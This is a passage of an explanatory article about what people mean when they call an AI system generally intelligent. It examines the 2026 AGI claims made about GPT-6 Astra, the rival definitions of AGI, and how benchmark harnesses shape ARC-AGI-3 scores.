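# What people ascribe to an AI system when they call it generally intelligent

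## What people claim when they call an AI generally intelligent

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a term for AI with broad, roughly human-level ability. Researchers have used it since the early 2000s without agreeing on a definition or a test, and AI companies now use it for what they are trying to build. Anyone who calls a system AGI is claiming that it has certain abilities, often including some that no one has tested. To judge the claim, a reader first has to find out which abilities the speaker means.

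### The statements of September 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra. Astra can write software, work on research problems, and operate ordinary computer programs through the screen, as an office worker would. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era," as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

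Brockman's other remarks to reporters were less definite than the slogan. On whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he said that "it might be about this model". *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (The Next Web, 2026) relays from the Washington Post that he left it "up to the reader to decide for themselves" and then added, "I think we're there." When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes this exchange from a report in The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

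Brockman spoke at more length in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said "we're into the AGI era now". He thought the turning point might be the previous model, Astra or the next one, but that somewhere in that stretch "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold." He is predicting what people will agree to call AGI. He doesn't name any ability that would make a system AGI, and he leaves open whether Astra is the model that crosses the threshold.

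Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim without hedging, writing "AGI has arrived" on the social network X. Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reproduces the whole post, which is five short sentences long. Two of them are about the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips that OpenAI used to train Astra and another 400,000 on the way, and none describes what Astra can do.

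Huang had made the same announcement in March, on different grounds, and it is hard to draw one consistent claim from his statements about AGI. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, recounts that the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed a test, which was whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang said that it could now, and pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. In the same conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. On an earnings call in August, he described the AGI milestone as senseless, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. He did not mention the billion-dollar company in his September post, as Roytburg (2026) observed in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

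Huang also had a financial interest in the answer. Nvidia supplied the chips and put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). That is a good reason to ask him for evidence, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, reviewed both men's statements a week after the launch. It reported in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither statement contained a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The Next Web attributes one of OpenAI's own phrases to Brockman, systems "generally smarter than humans", but his quoted remarks do not contain it.

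As evidence, Brockman singled out Astra's control of a computer, which he described as often superhuman in speed, and its score on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported both points and quoted the foundation that runs the test as saying "we are not claiming that it is AGI". OpenAI published dozens of other scores at the launch but left out GDPval, its own measure of economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* found the omission odd, since OpenAI's charter defines AGI by that kind of work. A list of good results is a test of AGI only if somebody has said which results count and how high they have to be.

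### How the term picked up its meanings

People had trouble defining intelligence before the term AGI existed. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing gave up on a definition and proposed a test instead. A machine would count as intelligent if a judge, reading a typed conversation, could not reliably tell it from a person.

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, coined the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper for a conference on nanotechnology. By Kahn's account, Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could do nearly any job that would otherwise need a human mind. Hardly anyone noticed, and in the early 2000s Shane Legg, who later cofounded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same phrase independently. Legg was working on a book with the computer scientists Ben Goertzel, Cassio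 Pennachin and others, and they needed a name for systems that could take on a wide range of problems, unlike the "narrow" machine learning programs of the day, which could each do only one task once trained. Goertzel had considered "real AI" and "strong AI" before Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence."

Ambition was part of the appeal. The field had come through a slump in the 1990s. Goertzel recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that if you talked then about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase".

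The original contrast was about breadth, but the definition in Goertzel's book already required more. An AGI had to have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solve varied problems in varied contexts, and learn to solve problems it did not know about when its makers built it. Kahn asks what degree is reasonable and which problems count. Legg's later, more casual version drops the self-understanding and requires an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do", without specifying which things or which people.

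Companies then made AGI a goal. DeepMind's founders put the term on the front page of their first business plan in 2010, and OpenAI wrote it into its mission in 2015. As more people used the term, they began applying it to more capable systems. Goertzel and the other early users expected machines to pass the human level at some point, but researchers have a separate name for AI far beyond that level, artificial superintelligence. In popular use, the two terms have merged. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence, and that others are really asking, "does it have a soul or is it conscious?" Information Age reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has lately called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". OpenAI's president, however, has welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

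### The separate things one word can ascribe

Someone who calls a system generally intelligent may mean that it can do many kinds of tasks, perform them well, learn new skills, act autonomously, or understand things as humans do. People tend to have all of these abilities to at least a fair degree, which is probably why one term seems enough, but machines often have some without the others.

Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, as distinct from how well it does any one of them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for everything else. The first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word in a text, were barely articulate but would attempt almost anything a user could put into words. Musser uses these two examples to show that breadth and level of performance are independent.

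Agüera y Arcas draws a bolder conclusion from the same facts. In a 2023 essay, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. He reasons that predicting the next word is an unusual narrow task, because doing it well requires a model to learn grammar and a great deal about the world, and a model that has learned these can be asked to do an open-ended range of things. A person could accept this argument and still think that the models of 2023 were poor at most of what they tried. "AGI has arrived" was old news in September 2026 by this standard, but it may be false by one that requires expert performance across the board, even if people using the two standards agree about everything Astra can do.

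Learning is a separate question from skill, because a system may gain many skills in training and few afterward. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, argues that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system learns new skills, and that measuring what it already knows is a mistake. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, would exclude today's models on similar grounds. He thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn better. Both are talking about efficiency, but the interviewer at Stratechery asked whether a system keeps learning while people use it. Brockman replied that the mechanism is a detail. He would accept a system that stores what it learns in its weights (the numbers inside the network that training sets) or one that writes notes to itself and reads them later, so long as it adapts to its user's needs. A critic who follows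 Bach and an executive who follows Brockman could therefore disagree about whether the same note-taking system can learn.

Autonomy concerns how much supervision a system needs. The economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. "It got the job done," Halperin told Roytburg. "But I had to sit there babysitting it for three hours." This would count as a success on a test that scores only the finished result, but it was closer to a failure for anyone who hoped to leave the job to the model. Autonomy doesn't imply generality, since a thermostat runs unattended for years but can do only one thing.

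Human-like understanding is the hardest of the five to define, and conversation is poor evidence for it. Eliza, a program that researchers at MIT wrote in the mid-1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by following fixed rules, with fallback lines such as "Tell me more". Some users believed that it understood them. In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a Turing test in a live competition, although it lacked most human cognitive skills.

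Fluent language may, however, reflect an ability to reason. In people, language is a distinct faculty, and some patients who lose the use of words through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas maintains that language models have no such clean separation between their linguistic abilities and their reasoning. If he is right, the human case is a bad guide to these systems and could mislead skeptics as easily as enthusiasts. In any case, an employer may need to know only whether Astra fills in a tax form correctly, which is a separate question from whether it understands the form the way an accountant does.

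### What people believe and what somebody has shown

Attributed capability is what people believe or say a system can do, whether or not anyone has tested it. Demonstrated capability is what a named system has been shown to do under stated conditions and at a stated success rate.

A claim of demonstrated capability includes a task, the conditions and a success rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that announced the model, reports such a result on SRE-Bench, a reverse engineering test in which a system has to work out the core logic of a piece of software without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. A user who has only one try should expect the lower figure. The claim "AGI has arrived" specifies no task, conditions or success rate, so it can't be checked until someone supplies them.

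People who doubt that an AI system is generally intelligent also make claims about what it can do. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there were no "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He may well be right, but he gave no example, so his remark is also a guess about abilities he had not tested. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, stayed closer to the evidence. She told the same magazine that a high score establishes strong performance on that test and cannot by itself put a system in a new category of intelligence.

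Johnson's point is about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The system tested is usually a model combined with a harness. The model is the trained network, and the harness is the software that runs it on a task and controls what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes when a session grows too long for the model to process at once, and it can search earlier parts of the session for details the notes missed. The model writes the notes, but the harness stores and returns them. Without the harness, the same model would lose track of the session. The harness can have a large effect on the score. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% in the test organizers' standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between steps.

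People retelling a result can also credit it to the wrong model. Within days of the two AGI statements, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids and had posed one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. The AGI Society points out that Astra alone has not necessarily shown what several of a company's systems have shown together.

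A careful judge of a claim like Huang's therefore first asks what the speaker means by general intelligence, then identifies which model and harness produced the evidence. The judge next decides what that evidence shows about general ability and whether any single score can represent it, then corrects for people's tendency to overestimate or underestimate abilities they haven't seen tested. Conclusions about work, danger, forecasts or rules are worth drawing only after these steps.

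## Finding out which definition a speaker is using

Most definitions of AGI belong to one of a few families, and a listener can often tell which one a speaker has in mind from the evidence the speaker offers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts the definitions by what they count as an achievement: paid work, performance on tasks, or how efficiently a system learns. Two people can therefore both say "human-level" and mean different things. If Astra fills in spreadsheets faster than a clerk, that may be evidence of AGI under an economic definition but not under one based on learning.

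### Economic definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To prove that a system meets this definition, somebody would have to list the work that people do for pay, decide how to weight it, and show that the system does more than half of it better than people do, with little supervision. The weighting matters a good deal because software engineering makes up a larger share of total wages than of total hours worked, while cleaning and cooking make up a smaller share.

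Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic, has proposed a more testable version, which Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) describe in *Pathways to AGI*. An AI agent passes Mann's "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and the employer decides to hire it without knowing it is a machine. Mann would say that "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI, has arrived once AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

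The charter doesn't exclude physical work, but many people who use similar wording do. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, early definitions covered anything a person could do, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics fell behind, most of the field narrowed the term to the tasks a person can do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones. An executive who says AI outperforms people at most valuable work may therefore be leaving out nurses, electricians and cooks.

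Rebecca Johnson, the evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, objects to the economic standard itself. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on labor markets, wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the definition favors productivity over things like care and ethical judgment. Her objection is strong if the charter is meant to define intelligence, but weaker if it is meant to mark the point at which AI changes the economy, since wages and markets are then the right things to look at. Even then, the standard can shift, because if AI makes a kind of work very cheap, that work becomes a smaller part of what the economy pays for and the system gets less credit for doing it.

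OpenAI also uses a second definition. Its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. Johnson asks which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools. In April 2026, the investor Alfred Lin asked Brockman whether the company had a formal definition. Brockman said it did, but that everyone has their own intuitions about AGI, and that in his own view "we're about 80% of the way there", according to the transcript *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026). He didn't tie the 80% to either of OpenAI's definitions, so it is hard to say what it measures. His September remark that "we're into the AGI era now" may mean that the remaining 20% had arrived.

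### Breadth and depth

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid in *Levels of AGI* (2023). One side of the grid is generality, which is either narrow or general. The other is performance, which starts at "No AI" and then has five levels:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult (the 50th percentile).
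- Expert: at the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Virtuoso: at the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than every human.

A general system has to reach its level across most of a wide range of nonphysical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, is at the Virtuoso level, but it is a narrow system. The comparison with skilled adults makes the higher levels demanding. A translation system, for example, has to match working translators, not just beat people who don't speak the language.

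Morris and her colleagues considered only what a system can do, not how it does it. She told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that whether models replicate anything humanlike is an important scientific question, but her group wanted a practical definition. So a critic who thinks language models only imitate understanding could accept every grade on the grid.

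The names of the levels can cause confusion. The grid put ChatGPT and other chatbots of its time at "Emerging AGI", so a speaker can call a fairly weak system AGI and be correct by its definition. Aguilera Briones points out that what most people had meant by AGI is closer to "Competent AGI". Naming the level when citing the grid helps prevent this confusion.

The grid also leaves out most of what an evaluator would need. *Levels of AGI* doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many tasks separate a general system from a narrow one, or how to measure the skilled adults. Morris called the choice of tasks "an active area of research". In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to having only two grades of generality. They propose five, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are, according to the survey *Defining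 AI Agents* (2026).

Later work has tried to supply the tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, starts from a list of human cognitive abilities and says that existing tests don't cover all of them or compare systems properly with people. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues take their tasks from the test batteries that psychologists use on people, and count a score of 100% as AGI.

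### Learning efficiency

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance because a developer with enough practice data for a task can produce a system that does that task well and can do nothing else. "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019) therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it got, and how far the test situations differ from those it had practiced on. If two systems start with the same knowledge and end up playing a new game equally well, but one needed ten rounds of practice and the other needed ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

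The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's tests, defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small turn-based games. To measure efficiency, the foundation had about 500 members of the public play them and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports that Astra, using the harness that preserved its reasoning, needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

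That is evidence of quick learning, but it covers only what Astra experienced inside the games. Chollet's definition also considers what a system brings to a task, and Astra had already been through an enormous training run. The designers tried to limit this advantage by building the games from very basic concepts, so that reading more text should not help much. People who compare the total amount a system has read with what a person reads, as Joscha Bach does, will still find Astra inefficient.

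Efficiency can also be measured in money. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, and Astra's 99.9% run on the semi-private games cost almost $19,000 in total. A speaker who says a system learns as efficiently as a person should specify whether they are comparing moves, training data or cost.

### The formal definition

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter set out in 2007 to define intelligence without reference to people. They described it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote this as a formula:

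$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything that takes in the agent's actions and gives back observations and rewards, such as a maze, a board game or a simulated stock market. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

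K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so it is small for simple environments and large for complicated ones. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its expected rewards over all environments, each multiplied by that environment's weight. A chess program would earn very little reward outside chess, so it would score poorly.

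Fletcher and Vu Khan credit this definition with being unusually precise for the field and with not tying intelligence to human likeness. But nobody can compute it for a real system, since no program can find the shortest program for every environment. The formula also gives a score without a threshold for AGI, so the score alone can't establish whether a system is AGI.

A deeper problem with K is that the length of a program depends on the reference machine, the idealized computer that runs it. Suppose that one agent earns full reward in environment A and none in B, and another agent does the reverse. On a machine where A takes 10 bits and B takes 20, the first agent scores about a thousand times higher on these two environments. On a machine that has B built in as a short command, B might take 10 bits and A 20, and the second agent would then score about a thousand times higher, even though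 neither agent has changed.

Changing the reference machine alters program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which is harmless in many areas of theory. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (2015) that it matters here, because the fixed number can be as large as one likes. For any computable agent, however foolish, some reference machine gives it a score as close as one likes to the maximum. Conversely, AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal of an intelligent agent, can score close to the minimum if one machine defines the agent and another defines the score. The ranking of agents therefore depends on a choice that the theory doesn't settle. One can insist on a "natural" machine, and most people would reject one built to favor a particular agent, but there is no generally accepted account of which machines are natural.

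### Astra under each definition

The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with proposed tests of general intelligence going back to Turing's, and noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. For both Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to originate something that its designers can't explain from its design, its table lists only "Prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier GPT models. It would be surprising if Astra were worse at conversation than its predecessors, but nobody has directly tested it on either test.

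The table below applies the definitions in this section, and a few older ones, to the public evidence from September 2026.

| Definition | What would count as proof | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| General as opposed to narrow | One system handles many unrelated kinds of task | Yes |
| Emerging AGI (*Levels of AGI*) | It matches an unskilled person on a wide range of nonphysical tasks | Yes |
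| Competent AGI (*Levels of AGI*) | It matches the median skilled adult on most such tasks | Untested |
| OpenAI's charter | It outperforms people at most paid work, with little supervision | Untested |
| ARC Prize's definition | It learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | Untested outside ARC-AGI-3 |
| ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness | It solves all the games, as people can | No (62.7%) |
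| Universal intelligence | None, since the score has no pass mark and nobody can compute it | No verdict possible |
| The "coffee test" | It enters a stranger's home and makes coffee | No, since Astra has no body |

The two clear yeses are for standards ChatGPT had already met by 2023. The "no" on ARC-AGI-3 is narrow, because Astra nearly finished the same games in the other harness. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve them under the standard conditions, where the model has to decide for itself what to write down. When it launched the test, ARC Prize also warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

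The charter's definition requires a comparison with people across most of the economy, so the published scores don't settle whether a system meets it. The results that the AGI Society lists include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Both enthusiasts and skeptics can find a score to quote, but each score gives only the percentage of tasks completed, without showing how people do on the same tasks. A system that completes 41.4% of a set of tasks is ahead of professionals who complete 30% and behind those who complete 90%.

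One proposal in the Society's comparison set its pass mark in advance. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage specified ten very different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus referred to these criteria in his response to Huang. People can dispute the choice of tasks, but a speaker who calls a system AGI by this standard is making a claim that could be shown to be false.

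### Rules for comparing definitions

Aguilera Briones doubts that more evidence about AI systems will end the disagreement, because the definitions measure different things and reflect different views of what matters. The 2026 proposal, DAF-AGI, is a procedure for scoring definitions on five criteria for how well they could serve as a public standard. It then adds an audit of who wrote the definition, who benefits from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may change it later.

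As a trial, Aguilera Briones used sources from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only performance-based definitions supported the claim. Psychometric, learning-efficiency and "capability ontology" definitions did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labor. A sixth position rejects the term "AGI" and so allows no yes-or-no answer.

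The verdicts are now dated, since the evidence on learning efficiency included a best competition score of 24% on an earlier ARC test, from well before Astra. One person also chose the definitions, did the scoring and ran the trial, and another judge might score them differently. The audit is more useful than the verdicts to an ordinary listener. If a company wrote its own definition, decides when it has met it and can revise it afterward, its announcement may still be right, but it is not independent evidence.

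Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives a mathematical argument that generality is always relative to a set of tasks. To call a system AGI, Majumdar holds, a speaker has to supply a family of tasks, the probability with which each comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as time, computing power and tools. Generality is then the performance one should expect on a task drawn at random:

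$$G_D(A;B)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D}\left[\Pi(\tau,A;B)\right]$$

In this formula, A is the agent, B the budget, τ a task, D the distribution of tasks and Π the measure of performance. Suppose an assistant completes every office task and fails every household task. It scores 0.9 if nine tasks in ten are office tasks and 0.1 if only one in ten is, and both scores are correct. For Majumdar, the phrase "generally intelligent" is undefined rather than false when no distribution of tasks is given.

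Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid choosing tasks by including every environment, but they still had to weight the environments. Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of reference machine, which sets those weights, can determine which agent scores higher. This choice therefore affects the result in much the same way as the choice of D.

Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status, if the change adds tasks on which the system's performance collapses. When scores run from 0 to 1, moving 1% of the probability to new tasks can lower the average by at most 0.01, so only a system within 0.01 of the pass mark could lose its status that way. Majumdar proves in another theorem that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case. An evaluator can still gather good evidence about one system on one stated set of tasks,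 which is enough for most decisions.

### Whether to keep the word

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks it is time to give up the term AGI. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single idea at the center. The vagueness did no harm in the early 2000s, when every AI system was far from meeting any definition of AGI and listeners needed only a rough idea of the direction the speaker meant. People could also expect AI to progress smoothly, from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate, so that a system would meet all the definitions at about the same time.

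AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that look similar or easier. As a result, Toner argues, today's systems meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, by her count, serious people announced that AGI had been achieved, while others still put it a decade or more away. In one conversation, one person can use "AGI" to mean a chatbot with tools, another an AI that could run civilization without humans, and a third a conscious copy of the human mind.

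Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, compares AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area to show that a destination can be real even if its boundary is vague. Someone who has driven there from Chicago may be unable to say exactly where the Bay Area began, and may argue with a passenger about whether they are in it yet, but they have clearly left Chicago and got somewhere. This is a good answer to people who conclude from the confusion over definitions that AGI was only ever a slogan.

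Irving's argument is a weaker answer to Toner, who grants that many useful concepts are fuzzy and that this one used to be useful, but objects to using it now. "The Bay Area" is precise enough for telling someone in Chicago where you're going, but a taxi driver in Oakland needs an address. Irving can be right that the word refers to something while Toner is right that someone making a decision needs a more exact one.

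The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that different problems need different abilities, and some abilities work against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. Her argument counts against the possibility of a single mind that is best at everything, but less clearly against weaker definitions of AGI, which require only that a system match people over a wide range of tasks.

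*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) argues against AGI as a research goal because the term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. The term also lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for, since a general system is supposedly for everything. The paper recommends that researchers state specific engineering and social goals and accept that there will be several. A defender could reply that the early AGI researchers needed a broad goal to get away from programs that did one thing each, though this reply was stronger when no one could build any other kind of program.

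The term "AGI" will probably stay in use, whoever has the better argument. Even Altman, who dismissed it as irrelevant marketing, went on to say that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", according to Information Age.

### What to ask, and what to say instead

A listener who hears that AGI has arrived can get most of the way to a checkable claim with a handful of questions:

- Which tasks do you mean, who chose them, and do they include physical work?
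- Which people are you comparing the system with: the average adult, a typical professional, or the best in the world?
- How often does it have to succeed, and with how much time, money, help and supervision?
- Are you crediting it with what it can already do, or with how quickly it learns?
- What result would make you withdraw the claim?

An answer to the last question is more useful than a long list of scores. Huang's billion-dollar company test, whatever its faults, at least described something an observer could watch for. A speaker who can't name such a result may only be expressing excitement, which is reasonable at a product launch but gives the listener nothing to check.

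Toner's advice to speakers is to work out why they wanted the word. Some want to say only that AI still has a long way to go, and they can say "AI that's far more capable than what we have today". Others expect the world to change abruptly at some point, and Toner suggests that they name the milestone they think will trigger the change. She offers four:

- Fully automated AI research and development, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace.
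- AI that is as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive and permanent job loss.
- Self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people to supply energy, chips or anything else, and could therefore do without them.
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it.

A system could reach one of these milestones without the others. An AI might automate AI research while depending entirely on people to run its power stations, and a conscious AI might be bad at most jobs. Speakers also predict a consequence for each milestone, which a listener can dispute separately. For example, someone might agree that AI will automate AI research but doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow.

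The milestones vary in how easy they are to check. A laboratory can check whether its research continues without the researchers, although people will argue over what counts as "fully" automated. Human-level adaptability is harder to check because people disagree about how to measure learning, and consciousness has no agreed test.

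## Identifying the system that earned the result

A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, settings and tools, and the time and money the tester allowed, but people usually quote it as a fact about the model alone. This does little harm when everyone runs models in much the same way, but in 2026 it misled people twice about results on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of unfamiliar games. In July it made one OpenAI model look weaker than it was, and in September it exaggerated how far Astra had improved on that model.

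### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a player

At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody explains the keys, the objects or the goal. The player has to work out what the actions do by trying them, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The first level of a game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Of the 135 games, 25 are open to anyone, 55 are "semi-private" and used for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private and used for a competition.

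The score compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number people need. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for a level that the AI completes:

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right)$$

Here *h* is the human baseline for the level and *a* is the number of actions the AI took. A level the AI doesn't complete scores zero. Later levels count more, and the final score is the average over all games, with a maximum of 100%. An AI that completes every level but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. One that matches the baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game and gets stuck on the last scores 66.7%. A low score can therefore come from taking too many actions or from getting stuck.

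Only moves in the game count as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system can compute for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The test therefore measures how much experience of the game a player needs, but not how much thinking it needs.

The human figure of 100% is also easy to misread. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people have solved each one. The baseline counts only players who finished the level, so it leaves out the many who got stuck. In the public-game data in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only two of 14 solved another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same logs that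 the average tester scored about 48%.

### The low scores of spring 2026

In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, the blogger ddxgz compared these scores with the human score of 100% and interpreted the difference as a gap in intelligence between models and people. The gap is about half as wide when the models are compared with the average tester, who scored 48%, but it is still very large.

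ARC Prize also looked for the cause in the models. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff went through 160 replays and records of the models' reasoning. The most common failure was that a model noticed what a key did but never worked out the rule behind it. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris and Frogger, or won a level without understanding why. In one game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, and it never cleared the second.

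Earlier results had already suggested that the software around the model mattered. On a variant of one public game, an earlier model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% in a harness built by researchers at Duke University. On another game it scored 0.0% both ways. ARC Prize concluded in *ARC-AGI-3* that handcrafted harnesses help with the games their designers had in mind and don't carry over to others, so it kept them off its official leaderboard. This was a sensible way to avoid measuring the designers' intelligence, but it also excluded software that gives a model no information about the games and only lets it remember what it has been doing.

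GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three GPT-5.6 models, scored 7.8% in July. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the figure "scandalous". It also puzzled OpenAI, since the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game.

### What OpenAI changed in July

OpenAI traced much of the trouble to two features of the official harness. One was that it discarded the private reasoning that models like Sol write before each reply. On every move, the model received the current state of the game and a record of earlier moves, reasoned about them, and replied with an action and perhaps a brief note. The harness kept only the action and the note. On the next move, the model could see which key it had pressed but not the plan behind it, so it had to work out the game again. With *retained reasoning*, the earlier reasoning stays in the conversation, and the model can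 continue with its plan.

The other problem was that the official harness kept at most 175,000 characters of history and deleted the oldest messages once a game went over the limit. A picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history has room for only about 42 pictures. In a long game, the model lost the record of its early experiments, from which it had learned what the keys do. *Compaction* replaces an overlong history with a summary, which drops the old pictures but can keep a conclusion such as "this key rotates the block".

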